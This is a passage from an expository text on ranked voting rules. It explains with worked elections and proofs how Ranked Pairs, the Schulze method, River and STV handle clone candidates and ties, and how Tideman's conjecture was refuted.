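
The final ranking is w x y z, and w wins. If w withdraws, the rule accepts x's victory over y and both clones' victories over z, so x wins. The clones' large defeats now determine only the order among the clones. Ranked Pairs also elects w if one voter changes w x y z to w x z y, the ballot that disrupted the search for clones.

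Tideman originally described the rule as a process of elimination among rankings. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways. Requiring x to be above y leaves 12 of these, and requiring w to be above x leaves 4, which all have w, x and y in that order and differ only in the position of z. None of the four has y above w, so the rule ignores y's victory over w. The clones' victories over z then leave only the ranking w x y z.

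In the twelve-voter election, the largest margins are 6, for a2 over a1 and for b over c. Ranked Pairs accepts both victories, then accepts those of a1 and a2 over b, each by 4. It skips c's victories over the two clones, each by 2, because both clones are already ranked above b, and b above c. The final ranking is a2, a1, b, c, so a2 wins. Without a2, Ranked Pairs accepts b over c and then a1 over b, skips c over a1, and elects a1. A clone wins in both cases, as under STV, though STV chose a1 when both clones stood.

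For a cycle of three candidates, Ranked Pairs and minimax give the same result. Minimax elects the candidate with the smallest defeat, and Ranked Pairs skips that defeat, which puts the same candidate on top. The two methods can differ with more candidates, because Ranked Pairs is based on comparing whole rankings. The better of two rankings is the one that respects the largest victory on which they disagree. The Ranked Pairs ranking is better than every other in this sense, and Tideman describes the method as akin to applying minimax to rankings instead of candidates.

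Ranked Pairs will therefore reverse any number of smaller victories to keep one larger victory. In the 48-voter election, it accepts the margins of 18 and 16, skips all those of 14, and elects v. v still wins if w or z withdraws, and w wins if v withdraws. Tideman grants that such absolute priority for larger margins might seem inappropriate, but thinks a rule based on margins needs it to be independent of clones.

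To see why, suppose we change Kemeny's rule by raising each margin to the power p before adding. With p = 1, four victories by 14 outweigh two by 16, as in the table above, but with p = 6 they no longer do. For any fixed p, enough extra clones would reverse the comparison again. The problem disappears only in the limit of large p, where no number of smaller victories can outweigh a larger one. *p-orderings* (2025) identifies Ranked Pairs as this limit of a family of rules that also includes Kemeny's.

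### Why clones cannot change the result

Tideman proved that Ranked Pairs is independent of clones when the margins are "differentiated apart from clones", meaning that no margin is zero and two victories have the same margin only when cloning forces them to. Example 4 meets this condition. The clones all beat z by 3, but these margins have to be equal because every voter ranks the clones on the same side of z. The other margins are 13, 9 and 5. The twelve-voter election doesn't quite meet the condition, because a2 beats a1 by the same margin as b beats c, and cloning doesn't force those margins to be equal. This is harmless here because the rule accepts both victories whichever comes first.

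His proof compares whole rankings. We can also follow the count one victory at a time, using a shortcut from Holliday and Pacuit's proof for Split Cycle, their own margin-based rule. For a clone set K, we assume for simplicity that the only equal margins are those between members of K and the same outsider. As with STV, we compare the full count with a reduced count that keeps only one clone, k.

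Each victory of k over an outsider z, or of z over k, in the reduced list becomes a batch of equal victories in the same direction in the full list, one for each clone. The full list also contains victories of clones over one another. Otherwise the lists are the same and in the same order.

We claim that the two counts make the same decision about every victory that involves an outsider. In particular, the full count accepts or skips each batch as a whole. Suppose this has been true so far, and the next victory is x over y. The rule skips it exactly when there is a chain of accepted victories from y to x, so we need to show that such a chain exists in both counts or in neither.

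- Suppose there is a chain in the full count. If it contains clones, cut out everything from the first clone to the last and put k in the gap. Every remaining link involves an outsider, so the reduced count has accepted it too. This gives a chain in the reduced count.
- Suppose there is a chain in the reduced count. If it contains k, put any one clone in k's place, choosing x or y itself if that is the clone in question. The full count accepted the corresponding victories for every clone, so this gives a chain in the full count.

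One victory in a batch also cannot affect whether the next is accepted. Accepting a clone's victory over z adds a link into z. Only a chain that starts at z could block another clone's victory over z, and a link into z cannot help form one. The same reasoning works in reverse when z beats the clones.

The claim has two consequences. The first is that the final ranking keeps the clones together, with z never between two of them. If the full count accepts a batch of victories over z, every clone is above z. If it skips the batch, chains lead from z to every clone, so every clone is below z.

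The other consequence is that withdrawing a clone does not move the group or change the order of the outsiders, since the reduced count stays the same, except perhaps for the name of k. If an outsider was at the top, it stays there, and if a clone was, one of the remaining clones is at the top afterwards. But the order within the group may change. When x withdraws from Example 4, the ranking goes from w x y z to y w z, because x's contests were the only reason for ignoring y's victory over w.

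The cut in the chain removes every victory of one clone over another, so a cycle among the clones cannot affect any decision about an outsider, however large its margins. This is what Tideman was looking for after minimax failed. The proof requires the two lists to have the same order. If unrelated victories have equal margins, their order is not fixed, and Zavist and Tideman later found an election with many such ties in which a clone's withdrawal changes the result.

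### What else Ranked Pairs offers

Tideman also proved that Ranked Pairs has three other properties, which no earlier rule that he examined had combined with independence of clones.

Ranked Pairs always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Nobody beats this candidate, who therefore cannot be part of a cycle, so the rule never skips any of their victories. Likewise, if every member of a group beats everyone outside it, the whole group finishes above the rest, and we can find the winner by looking only at the smallest such group.

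Ranked Pairs is also monotonic, meaning that the winner still wins if a voter moves it up. This move can only increase the winner's margins over other candidates and reduce their margins over the winner. The winning ranking has the winner on top, so it respects every victory that has grown, and any victories over the winner that it reverses have shrunk. If this ranking was better than every other before, it still is.

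The last property is resolvability, which means that whenever candidates tie, one more ballot could make any of them the sole winner. For Ranked Pairs, that ballot copies a tied ranking that has the chosen candidate on top. It adds one to the margin of every victory the ranking respects and subtracts one from the margin of every victory it reverses, which is enough to put that ranking ahead of the others.

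Tideman's results for the main rules are as follows:

| Rule | Elects Condorcet winners | Monotonic | Resolvable | Independent of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STV | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GOCHA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for pairs |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except with some ties |

Holliday and Pacuit note that under Ranked Pairs, extra voters who rank a winning candidate first can make that candidate lose, so a candidate's supporters may do better by not voting. This can never happen under minimax.

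A candidate whom everybody considers worse than another can also change the result under Ranked Pairs, as long as the two are not clones. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, prove this with an example, and a smaller election with 13 voters shows the same thing:

- 3 voters: d b a c
- 4 voters: b a c d
- 4 voters: c d b a
- 2 voters: b d a c

Every voter ranks b above a. Without a, b beats c by 5, c beats d by 3 and d beats b by 1. Ranked Pairs skips d's victory over b and elects b. When a runs, d beats a by 5 and a beats c by 5, so Ranked Pairs places d above c before it reaches c's victory over d. It skips that victory, then accepts d's one-vote victory over b, and d wins. Independence of clones doesn't apply, because two voters rank d between b and a, so a and b aren't clones.

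Döring and colleagues propose a variant called River, which is also independent of clones and avoids this problem. River skips a victory if accepting it would complete a cycle or if the loser already has an accepted defeat. In the 13-voter election, everyone prefers b to a, so River first accepts b's victory over a and then skips d's victory over a. It then accepts c's victory over d, and b wins whether or not a stands. River keeps exactly one defeat for each losing candidate, which makes its results easier to check by hand.

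Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, another repair of minimax, are both based on margins, treat all voters and all candidates equally, elect Condorcet winners, and are monotonic, resolvable and independent of clones. Yet Holliday and Pacuit report that in some elections the two methods have no winner in common. Tideman conjectured that Ranked Pairs was the only rule based on margins with all these properties. If he had been right, it would have been the natural extension of majority rule to elections with more than two candidates, because with only two, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters and candidates equally and is monotonic and resolvable.

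## How does the Schulze method keep clones from changing the result?

The Schulze method is a counterexample to Tideman's conjecture. Like Ranked Pairs, it uses only the head-to-head margins, but it compares two candidates by the strongest chain of victories from each to the other, rather than accepting some victories and skipping others. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997, and the Debian software project adopted it in June 2003. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), which he has kept up to date, Schulze counts more than 200 organizations using the method in October 2026.

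### Strongest paths

A path from x to y is a chain of head-to-head victories that starts at x, ends at y and includes no candidate twice. Its strength is the smallest margin of victory in the chain. S(x, y) is the strength of the strongest path from x to y, or 0 if there is no path. Candidate x outranks y if S(x, y) > S(y, x), and a candidate wins if nobody outranks them.

In the twelve-voter election, c beats a2 by 2. Minimax would count this defeat against a2. Under the Schulze method, however, a2 has a path of strength 4 to c, because a2 beats b by 4 and b beats c by 6. The strongest path from c to a2 is the direct victory by 2, so a2 outranks c despite losing to c head to head.

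Holliday and Pacuit define the rule this way and call it Beat Path. Schulze also lets paths include ties and defeats, which does not change who wins. He allows other measures of a victory's size, such as the number of votes for the winning side. If every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, these measures put the victories in the same order as margins do.

### Finding the paths

With ten candidates, there are 109,601 possible routes from one candidate to another, so checking them all by hand is out of the question. Schulze uses a standard method from computer science, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm:

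1. Draw up a table with a row and a column for each candidate. Enter the margin of every victory, and 0 everywhere else.
2. Take each candidate i in turn as a stopover. For every other pair j and k, see whether going from j to k by way of i is stronger than the current entry. If it is, replace the entry. In symbols, S(j, k) becomes max{S(j, k), min{S(j, i), S(i, k)}}.
3. Once every candidate has served as the stopover, the table contains the strengths of all the strongest paths.

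One pass is enough because at each stage the table holds the strongest paths that use only the stopovers tried so far. A path through the next candidate visits it once, so it splits there into two parts that the table already covers. The procedure uses three nested loops, and the outermost loop must go through the stopovers. Schulze warns that in any other order, a single pass may miss some of the strongest paths.

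For n candidates, the algorithm makes n(n − 1)(n − 2) comparisons, which is 24 for four candidates, 720 for ten and 970,200 for a hundred. The running time is therefore cubic, so doubling the number of candidates makes it roughly eight times as long.

In the twelve-voter election, the stopovers have these effects:

| Stopover | Entries that improve |
|---|---|
| a1 | c to b, from 0 to 2 |
| a2 | None |
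| b | a1 to c and a2 to c, from 0 to 4 |
| c | a1 to a2, b to a1 and b to a2, from 0 to 2 |

The finished table gives the strength of the strongest path from the row candidate to the column candidate:

| | a1 | a2 | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | – | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a2 | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 2 | – | 6 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

Candidate a2 outranks a1 by 6 to 2, and b and c by 4 to 2 each, so a2 wins. If a2 withdraws, its row and column disappear and the other numbers stay the same. Then a1 outranks both b and c by 4 to 2 and wins. Ranked Pairs elects the same winner in both cases.

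### Why somebody always wins

Even when head-to-head victories form a cycle, there is always a candidate whom nobody outranks. Schulze proves this by showing that outranking is transitive, meaning that if a outranks b and b outranks c, then a outranks c.

The proof relies on joining paths. For any three candidates a, b and c, a path from a to b followed by one from b to c gives a path from a to c, and if it visits any candidate twice, we can cut out the loop. So S(a, c) is at least as large as the smaller of S(a, b) and S(b, c).

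Now suppose a outranks b and b outranks c, but a does not outrank c. Then S(c, a) is at least as large as S(a, c). Look at the smallest of the three numbers S(a, b), S(b, c) and S(c, a):

- If S(a, b) is the smallest, or ties for smallest, we can go from b to c to a along paths that are at least as strong. So S(b, a) ≥ S(a, b), and a does not outrank b after all.
- If S(b, c) is the smallest, or ties for smallest, the same argument with the route from c to a to b shows that b does not outrank c.
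- If S(c, a) is smaller than both of the others, the route from a to b to c is stronger than any path from c to a. So a does outrank c.

Each case contradicts our assumption. To find a winner, we start with any candidate and repeatedly move to one who outranks the current candidate. Because outranking is transitive, we never return to an earlier candidate, so we eventually reach one whom nobody outranks.

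### Cutting clones out of a path

As with the other two rules, we compare the full election with a reduced one that keeps a single clone, k, from the clone set K. Every clone has the same margin as k against any given outsider. Schulze proves that path strengths are also the same in both elections, except for paths from one clone to another.

The strongest path from one outsider to another has the same strength in the full and reduced elections. If a path in the full election visits some clones, we can replace everything from the first clone to the last with k. The remaining links all involve an outsider, so they have the same margins in the reduced election. Removing links can't lower the smallest margin, so the new path is at least as strong. Conversely, if a path in the reduced election contains k, replacing k with any clone gives an equally strong path in the full election.

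For example, suppose a beats clone g by 5, g beats clone h by 2, and h beats b by 7. This path from a to b has strength 2. If a single candidate k replaces the clones, the path from a to k to b has strength 5. The full election also has a path of strength 5, from a to g to b, because g is a clone of h and so must also beat b by 7.

If we end a path from an outsider to a clone at the first clone it reaches, and call that clone k, we get a path to k in the reduced election that is at least as strong. Conversely, changing only the last candidate turns any path to k into an equally strong path to whichever clone we choose.

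**From a clone to an outsider.** Begin at the last clone on the path instead, and the same argument works.

Each outsider therefore outranks the same outsiders in both elections. An outsider outranks every clone if it outranks k, and otherwise it outranks none of them. Likewise, either every clone outranks a given outsider or none does. So an outsider wins the full election exactly when it wins the reduced one.

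If an outsider outranks k, no clone can win. If no outsider does, only other clones might outrank a clone. Outranking is transitive, so clones cannot outrank one another in a cycle. There must therefore be a clone whom no other clone outranks, and that clone wins. Without transitivity, such a cycle could make every clone lose even though no outsider outranked any of them, similar to how clones lose under minimax. A path between two clones may run through outsiders, but this can affect only which clone wins.

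Unlike the proof for Ranked Pairs, this proof does not require different victories to have different margins. It also uses only the margins, not the ballots, so it covers what *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) calls pseudo-clones, which are candidates who are not clones but have the same head-to-head results against everyone else. For example, if three voters rank x z y, y z x and x y z, then x and y are not clones, because z comes between them on two of the ballots, but they both beat z by 1.

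### A strong cycle inside weaker ones

Tideman's Example 5 is the 27-voter election that he used against minimax even after restricting it to the candidates whom GOCHA selects:

| Place | 7 voters | 3 voters | 6 voters | 3 voters | 5 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | v | z | y | w | z | y |
| 2nd | w | y | z | x | x | x |
| 3rd | x | v | w | v | v | v |
| 4th | y | w | x | z | w | w |
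| 5th | z | x | v | y | y | z |

The clones v, w and x form a strong cycle (9, 11 and 7), and each of them is also in a weaker cycle with y and z (3, 5 and 1). The strengths of the strongest paths are:

| | v | w | x | y | z | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | – | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| w | 7 | – | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| x | 7 | 7 | – | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 3 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 |

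Minimax uses the last column of the table and elects y, while the Schulze method uses the rest of the table. Every clone has a path of strength 3 to each outsider, and every outsider's path back has strength 1, so all three clones outrank both outsiders. The large margins between the clones affect only the top left corner, where v outranks w and x by 9 to 7 each and so wins the election.

Ranked Pairs reaches the same result differently. It accepts w's victory over x and v's victory over w, and skips x's victory over v. It then accepts y's victory over z and the clones' victories over y, and skips z's victories over the clones. The final ranking is v w x y z.

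If v withdraws, w wins under all three rules:

| Standing | Minimax | Schulze | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | y | v | v |
| Without v | w | w | w |

Only minimax lets v's presence hand the victory to an outsider.

### Minimax for groups

Schulze describes his method as a slight modification of minimax. Minimax considers the worst defeat of a single candidate. We can also define the worst defeat of a group as the largest margin by which any candidate outside the group beats any candidate inside it, or 0 if none does. Defeats within the group don't count. In Example 5, v's worst defeat is by 7, but the worst defeat of the group v, w, x is by only 1.

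Schulze proves that S(x, y) equals the smallest worst defeat among all groups that contain y but not x. Any path from x to y has to enter each of these groups, and the link by which it enters can't be stronger than that group's worst defeat. So no path from x to y can be stronger than the smallest of these worst defeats.

When m is above zero, we can find a path from x to y that is as strong as m by starting with x and gradually collecting the candidates whom x can reach through victories of at least m. Until we collect y, the remaining candidates form a group that contains y but not x. That group's worst defeat is at least m, so a collected candidate beats one of its members by at least m, and we can collect that member too. Eventually we reach y.

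This also shows why y loses Example 5. Because v beats y by 3, any group that contains y but not v has a worst defeat of at least 3. But v belongs to a group whose worst defeat is by 1. Minimax does not account for this because it counts v's defeat by x the same as a defeat by an outsider.

The two methods usually agree. Schulze cites computer simulations that Wright published in 2009, which compared how often the rules chose the same winner:

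| Candidates | Schulze and minimax | Schulze and Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| 7 | 98.9% | 90.0% |

The percentages show that the Schulze method needs to depart from minimax only rarely to be independent of clones. They come from random elections, so we can't use them to estimate how often the rules would disagree in real ones.

### Where Schulze and Ranked Pairs disagree

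Ranked Pairs discards a victory for good when it skips it, while the Schulze method keeps every victory available to every path. The first example in Schulze's paper shows how this can change the winner. It has 21 voters:

- 8 voters: a c d b
- 2 voters: b a d c
- 4 voters: c d b a
- 4 voters: d b a c
- 3 voters: d c b a

There are no clones, and no two victories have the same margin. Ranked Pairs proceeds as follows:

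| Victory | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| d over b | 17 | Accept |
| c over b | 9 | Accept |
| a over c | 7 | Accept |
| b over a | 5 | Skip, because a is above c and c is above b |
| c over d | 3 | Accept |
| d over a | 1 | Skip, because a is above c and c is above d |

Ranked Pairs ranks the candidates a, c, d, b, so a wins. Under the Schulze method, d wins. The strongest path from a to d goes through c and has strength 3. The strongest path from d to a goes through b and has strength 5, because d beats b by 17 and b beats a by 5. Ranked Pairs discards b's victory over a before it compares a with d, so d has only its own one-vote victory over a.

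The Schulze ranking is d a c b, which reverses victories of 5 and 3. The Ranked Pairs ranking reverses victories of 5 and 1, so it fits the margins better as a whole. But a lost to b by 5, whereas d's only defeat was by 3, and minimax would elect d too. So a has the better case to be at the top if the aim is a complete ranking, but d seems the more natural choice if the election only has to fill one office.

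Munger, a critic whom Schulze quotes, points out another advantage of discarding victories: if the winner under Ranked Pairs withdraws, the runner-up wins. The winner has no accepted defeats, so no chain of accepted victories between two other candidates can pass through the winner. Under the Schulze method, a path between two losers can pass through the winner, so the winner's withdrawal can change how the others compare. Munger claimed that the runner-up could even drop to last place. Schulze proves that this is impossible if "runner-up" means a candidate whom only the winner outranks and "last place" means sole last place.

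The Schulze method is also harder to follow as a count because it has no sequence of decisions. *Obvious Independence of Clones* notes that STV has natural rounds that each eliminate one candidate, and Ranked Pairs has rounds that each add one victory, but the Schulze method has none. Even when the table of path strengths is complete, whoever runs the count must choose an order in which to compare the candidates. The paper proves that the method therefore fails a stricter standard for how a count unfolds, which the other two rules meet.

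The two margin-based rules, the Schulze method and Ranked Pairs, share some faults. According to Holliday and Pacuit, adding voters who rank the winner first can make that candidate lose under either rule. Adding a candidate whom everyone ranks below another can also change the winner under either rule, provided the two aren't clones.

### What became of Tideman's conjecture

The Schulze method is a counterexample to the conjecture if it has all the required properties and sometimes elects a different candidate from Ranked Pairs. It uses only the margins and treats all voters and all candidates equally, and the proof above shows that it is independent of clones. It elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because that candidate directly beats every other candidate and no path of victories leads back to the Condorcet winner.

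The Schulze method is also monotonic. If a voter moves the winner up, no path from the winner gets weaker and no path to the winner gets stronger, so no other candidate comes to outrank the winner.

Resolvability has two meanings. In Tideman's version, one extra ballot can break a tie in favour of any tied candidate. Holliday and Pacuit call this single-voter resolvability, to distinguish it from asymptotic resolvability, which concerns how rare ties become as the electorate grows. Schulze proves that his method has both properties, but he calls the second one decisiveness. His version of the first is slightly stricter than Tideman's, because the extra ballot must put the chosen candidate alone at the top, so the Schulze method is also resolvable in Tideman's sense.

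The proof also explains how to fill in the extra ballot. To make a tied candidate x win:

- Rank x first.
- Rank every other candidate below the one who comes just before them on the strongest path from x.
- Rank candidates with stronger paths to x above those with weaker ones.

Schulze shows that these instructions never conflict. The first two strengthen the strongest paths from x by adding a vote to every link. Together with the third, they ensure that every path from another candidate y to x has a link that was no larger than S(x, y) and has now lost a vote, so x outranks every other candidate. In the cycle with the three ballots a b c, b c a and c a b, all the paths have strength 1 and all three candidates tie. Adding another a b c ballot makes candidate a the only winner, because a now beats b by 2, b beats c by 2, and c's victory over a becomes a tie.

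The Schulze method thus has every property on Tideman's list, yet it elects d in the 21-voter election, where Ranked Pairs elects a, which refutes the conjecture. According to Schulze's comparison of voting rules, River also elects Condorcet winners and is monotonic, resolvable and independent of clones. River also elected a different candidate from Ranked Pairs in the earlier 13-voter election. When there are more than two candidates, at least three different rules therefore satisfy the properties that single out majority rule for two, even if independence of clones is also required.

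## Do ties undo the protection?

The proofs for STV and Ranked Pairs do not cover most ties. Two candidates may share last place in a round of STV, two victories may have the same margin under Ranked Pairs or the Schulze method, and several candidates may still be level after the count under any of the three rules. Most of these ties do no harm with sensible tie-breaking. The exception is the original form of Ranked Pairs, where a clone can change the result if enough victories have equal margins.

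### Following every way of breaking a tie

Tideman divides a voting rule into a part that turns the ballots into a set of winners and a part that picks a single winner from that set. If a tie arises during the count, he follows the count under every way of breaking it, and the set contains every candidate who wins at least one of these counts. Later authors call this parallel-universes tie-breaking.

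Here is a small STV election with such a tie:

- 3 voters: a b c
- 2 voters: b a c
- 2 voters: c b a

Candidates b and c share last place with two ballots each. If b is eliminated, a beats c by 5 to 2. If c is eliminated, b beats a by 4 to 3. So a and b are both winners.

With this convention, STV is independent of clones even with ties. As in the proof without ties, an outsider who can go out next in the full count can also go out next in the reduced count, which keeps only one clone. Conversely, if an outsider can go out next in the reduced count, then in the full count any clones with smaller piles go out first and pass their ballots to the other clones, after which the same outsider can go out. If the lone clone can go out next in the reduced count, the clones' piles in the full count add up to no more than any outsider's pile, so all the clones can go out one after another.

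Tideman notes that election officials usually break a tie for last place when it arises, and his alternative is impractical without a computer. Drawing lots in each round would not reward clones either, as long as voters rank the candidates strictly. When a clone is eliminated and another remains, the outsiders' piles stay the same, so the draw among the outsiders is only postponed. Breaking ties by a fixed list of candidates is riskier. Suppose the last round is a tie between b and the surviving clone, and the list favours a1 over b but b over a2. The clones then win if a1 survives and lose if a2 does.

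Following every branch can take a long time. Delemazure and Peters note that deciding whether a given candidate can win under STV with some way of breaking the ties is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential running times in the worst cases. They don't expect this to matter in political elections with a moderate number of candidates, because the running time of one algorithm roughly doubles with each extra candidate. The piles depend only on which candidates remain, so the algorithm can track sets of survivors instead of orders of elimination. With twelve candidates, there are 4,096 possible sets and 479,001,600 possible orders.

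*Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) reports that 9.2 percent of the profiles in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, have more than one possible STV winner. The rate should be much lower in large public elections, where exact ties are rarer.

### Choosing among the tied winners

Tideman's definition of independence of clones concerns only the set of winners, so a rule can satisfy it and still reward clones when choosing one winner from that set.

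Suppose five voters prefer a to b and five prefer b to a. If a draw gives each tied candidate the same chance, b wins half the time. Now a's party nominates a clone, a', and the ten voters split evenly between a and a'. All three candidates tie under Ranked Pairs and under the Schulze method, so b's chance falls to one in three. With nine evenly matched clones instead of two, it would be one in ten.

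Tideman's remedy is to draw a ballot at random and elect the tied candidate ranked highest on it. Five of the ten ballots put b above every clone, so b has a one-half chance of winning however many clones there are. This works in general because every ballot ranks the clones together. If the drawn ballot ranks several of the tied candidates equally highest, one of them is picked at random. That doesn't reward clones either, because no voter ranks a clone equal to an outsider.

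*Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) illustrates a drawback of the random ballot. Half the voters rank a b c and the other half rank c b a, so all three candidates have the same Borda score. An equal draw gives each of them one chance in three. A random ballot elects a or c, and never b, although b is the only candidate nobody ranks last. However, Aziz and colleagues argue that the random ballot discourages insincere voting, because a voter's own insincere ballot might break the tie.

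### A clone that changes the Ranked Pairs winners

Equal margins are a more serious problem for Ranked Pairs, because the order of the victories determines which ones the rule skips. Tideman again tried every order of the tied victories and counted everyone who won under some order. He conjectured that this version was independent of clones in all cases. Two years later, Zavist and Tideman disproved the conjecture with an election of nine voters and seven candidates, in which b and b' are clones:

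| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | d | e | b | c | d | a | a | f | f |
| 2nd | e | b | b' | f | c | b' | c | e | e |
| 3rd | b | b' | f | a | a | b | b' | a | b' |
| 4th | b' | f | c | d | e | c | b | c | b |
| 5th | f | c | a | e | b | d | d | b' | d |
| 6th | a | a | d | b | b' | e | e | b | c |
| 7th | c | d | e | b' | f | f | f | d | a |

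All 21 head-to-head victories are by either 3 or 1:

- **By 3:** a, b, b' and c beat d; d beats e; e beats b and b'; b and b' beat f; f beats a.
- **By 1:** a beats b, b' and e; b beats b' and c; b' beats c; c beats a and e; e beats f; f beats c and d.

Candidate a can win if the rule takes the victories in this order:

| Victory | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c over d | 3 each | Accept |
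| d over e, e over b', b' over f | 3 each | Accept |
| f over a | 3 | Skip, because a is above d, e, b' and f |
| b' over d | 3 | Skip, because d is above e and e is above b' |
| e over b | 3 | Skip, because b is above d and d is above e |
| b over f | 3 | Accept |
| a over b, b over c | 1 each | Accept |
| c over a | 1 | Skip, because a is above b and b is above c |

The final ranking is a b c d e b' f, whatever the order of the remaining victories. Three outsiders (c, d and e) now rank between the clones b and b'.

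Without b', a cannot win under any order. For a to win, the rule must skip f's victory over a, which requires a chain of victories by 3 from a to f. The only such chain left runs from a through d, e and b to f, so it puts b and f below d. But c beats d by 3 and nobody beats c by 3, so c always ranks above d, and therefore above b and f. Only b and f beat c, so no chain can lead from a to c, and the rule accepts c's victory over a. Each of b, c, e and f can win under some order.

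When both clones stand, b' provides a link in the chain that cancels a's defeat by f, while b stays near the top and provides the link that cancels a's defeat by c. A single candidate cannot be in both places. Cloning forces b and b' to have equal margins over d. That tie is harmless by itself, but these margins also equal d's margin over e and e's margins over the clones. The rule can therefore skip e's victory over b in the cycle of b, d and e, but skip the victory of b' over d in the cycle of b', d and e.

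This affects the final choice too. If b' stands and the winner is chosen by drawing a random ballot, a wins when the ballot drawn belongs to voter 6 or voter 7, who both rank a first. Its chance of winning is therefore two in nine, and it drops to zero if b' withdraws.

### Letting one voter order the tied pairs

Zavist and Tideman repair the rule by using one voter's ranking to break the ties:

1. Choose a tie-breaking voter. If that voter's ranking contains ties, settle them at random.
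2. Write each pair of candidates in the order in which this voter ranks them.
3. Sort pairs with equal margins by their first member, following the voter's ranking, and then by their second member.
4. If a margin is zero, treat the candidate whom this voter ranks higher as the head-to-head winner.

Voter 6's ballot, a b' b c d e f, puts the pairs with a margin of 3 in the order ad, af, b'd, b'e, b'f, bd, be, bf, cd, de. The rule accepts the first nine victories and skips d's victory over e, because e is already above b and b is above d. After the rule processes the victories with a margin of 1, the final ranking is e b b' f c a d. If b' withdraws, the ranking is e b f c a d, and e still wins.

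The tie-breaking voter doesn't necessarily benefit. Voter 6 ranks a first and e second to last, but e wins and a finishes second to last. The voter's ranking only determines when each pair is considered, so ranking a first also means that f's victory over a is considered earlier.

This way of ordering the pairs keeps clones together. Suppose the final ranking put clone g above clone h, with one or more outsiders and no other clones between them. Let z be the outsider between them whose pair with g comes up first. The voter's ranking sorts each clone's pairs with outsiders in the same way, so h's pair with z also comes up before h's pairs with the other outsiders between g and h.

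When the rule reaches the pair of g and z, it has not yet accepted a victory of g over any of the outsiders in between, so no chain leads from g to z. The final ranking still puts g above z, so g must beat or tie z head to head. By the same reasoning, z must beat or tie h. But g and h are clones and have the same margin against z, so both margins must be zero. The tie-breaking voter must then rank z below g and above h, which is impossible for clones.

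### Stacks

To complete the proof, Zavist and Tideman describe the possible results of Ranked Pairs without referring to the order of the list. They call a ranking a stack if, whenever x is above y, a chain of candidates runs from x down to y in which each candidate's margin over the next is at least as large as y's margin over x. If x beats y, the direct comparison is enough. The condition is restrictive only when the ranking places x above y even though y beats x.

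The stacks are exactly the rankings that the original rule can produce. The rule reverses a victory only after it has accepted a chain that is at least as strong, so every ranking it produces is a stack. Conversely, we can produce any stack by breaking ties in favour of the victories that agree with it.

If a stack keeps the clones together, replacing the whole group with one clone, k, gives a stack for the reduced election, since any chain through the group can go through k instead. The group's internal order is also a stack for an election among the clones alone. Conversely, replacing k in any stack for the reduced election with a stack of the clones gives a stack for the full election.

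So any outsider who can win the reduced election can also win the full one. Under the original rule, adding clones can add outsiders to the set of winners but never remove any. The extra winners come from stacks that separate clones, such as a b c d e b' f, which the repaired rule never produces. Because the tie-breaking voter also ranks the clones next to one another, the same voter produces the same ranking before and after a clone withdraws, except in how it orders the clones.

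### Who should break the ties?

The original rule is also hard to compute. Brill and Fischer (2012) proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that finding its winners is NP-complete. The nine-voter election has ten victories by 3 votes and eleven by 1, and breaking the ties between equal margins can produce about 145 trillion orders.

Fixing one order of the pairs in advance makes the count fast, and researchers in computational voting theory mostly study this version. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) shows that this version is P-complete, meaning the count takes polynomial time but is probably hard to speed up by dividing it among many processors. However, a fixed order can favour some candidates before anyone has voted, and it can separate clones, as the order that elected a did.

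Zavist and Tideman's version is fast, independent of clones and fair to the candidates, but it does not treat the voters equally. In the nine-voter election, b wins if voter 1 breaks the ties and c wins if voter 2 does, so the result could change if these two voters swapped ballots.

Berker and colleagues discuss a way to restore equal treatment, which is to repeat the count with each voter as the tie-breaker and declare everyone who wins at least once a winner. The nine-voter election then needs only nine counts:

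| Tie-breaking voters | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 5 | b |
| 2, 8 and 9 | c |
| 3, 6 and 7 | e |

The winners are b, c and e whether or not b' stands. Since each count is independent of clones, so is the combined result. The four versions compare as follows:

| How Ranked Pairs breaks ties | Independent of clones | Fast to compute | Treats candidates equally | Treats voters equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
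| Every possible order | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One order fixed in advance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One voter's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every voter's ranking in turn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

River, the variant that keeps one defeat for each losing candidate, is easier to compute. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every candidate who can win under some way of breaking the ties.

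### Ties under the Schulze method

Equal margins don't affect the Schulze method's independence of clones, because the method can find its set of winners without ordering equal victories. To choose among tied winners, Schulze ranks the voters at random and goes down the list. If a voter agrees with one of two equal victories and disagrees with the other, the one the voter agrees with counts as stronger. If one voter's preferences would make the order of strengths circular, the comparisons in that circle stay open for later voters. A random ranking of the candidates settles whatever is still open at the end.

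One of his examples has five voters:

- 2 voters: a b c
- 2 voters: b c a
- 1 voter: c a b

Candidate b beats c by 3, a beats b by 1, and c beats a by 1. The strongest paths between a and b have strength 1 in both directions, so a and b tie. If the first voter on the list ranks a > b > c, a's victory over b counts as stronger than c's victory over a, and a wins. If the first voter ranks b > c > a, c's victory over a counts as stronger, and b wins. A voter who ranks c > a > b agrees with both victories, so the next voter decides. Candidates a and b each win half the time.

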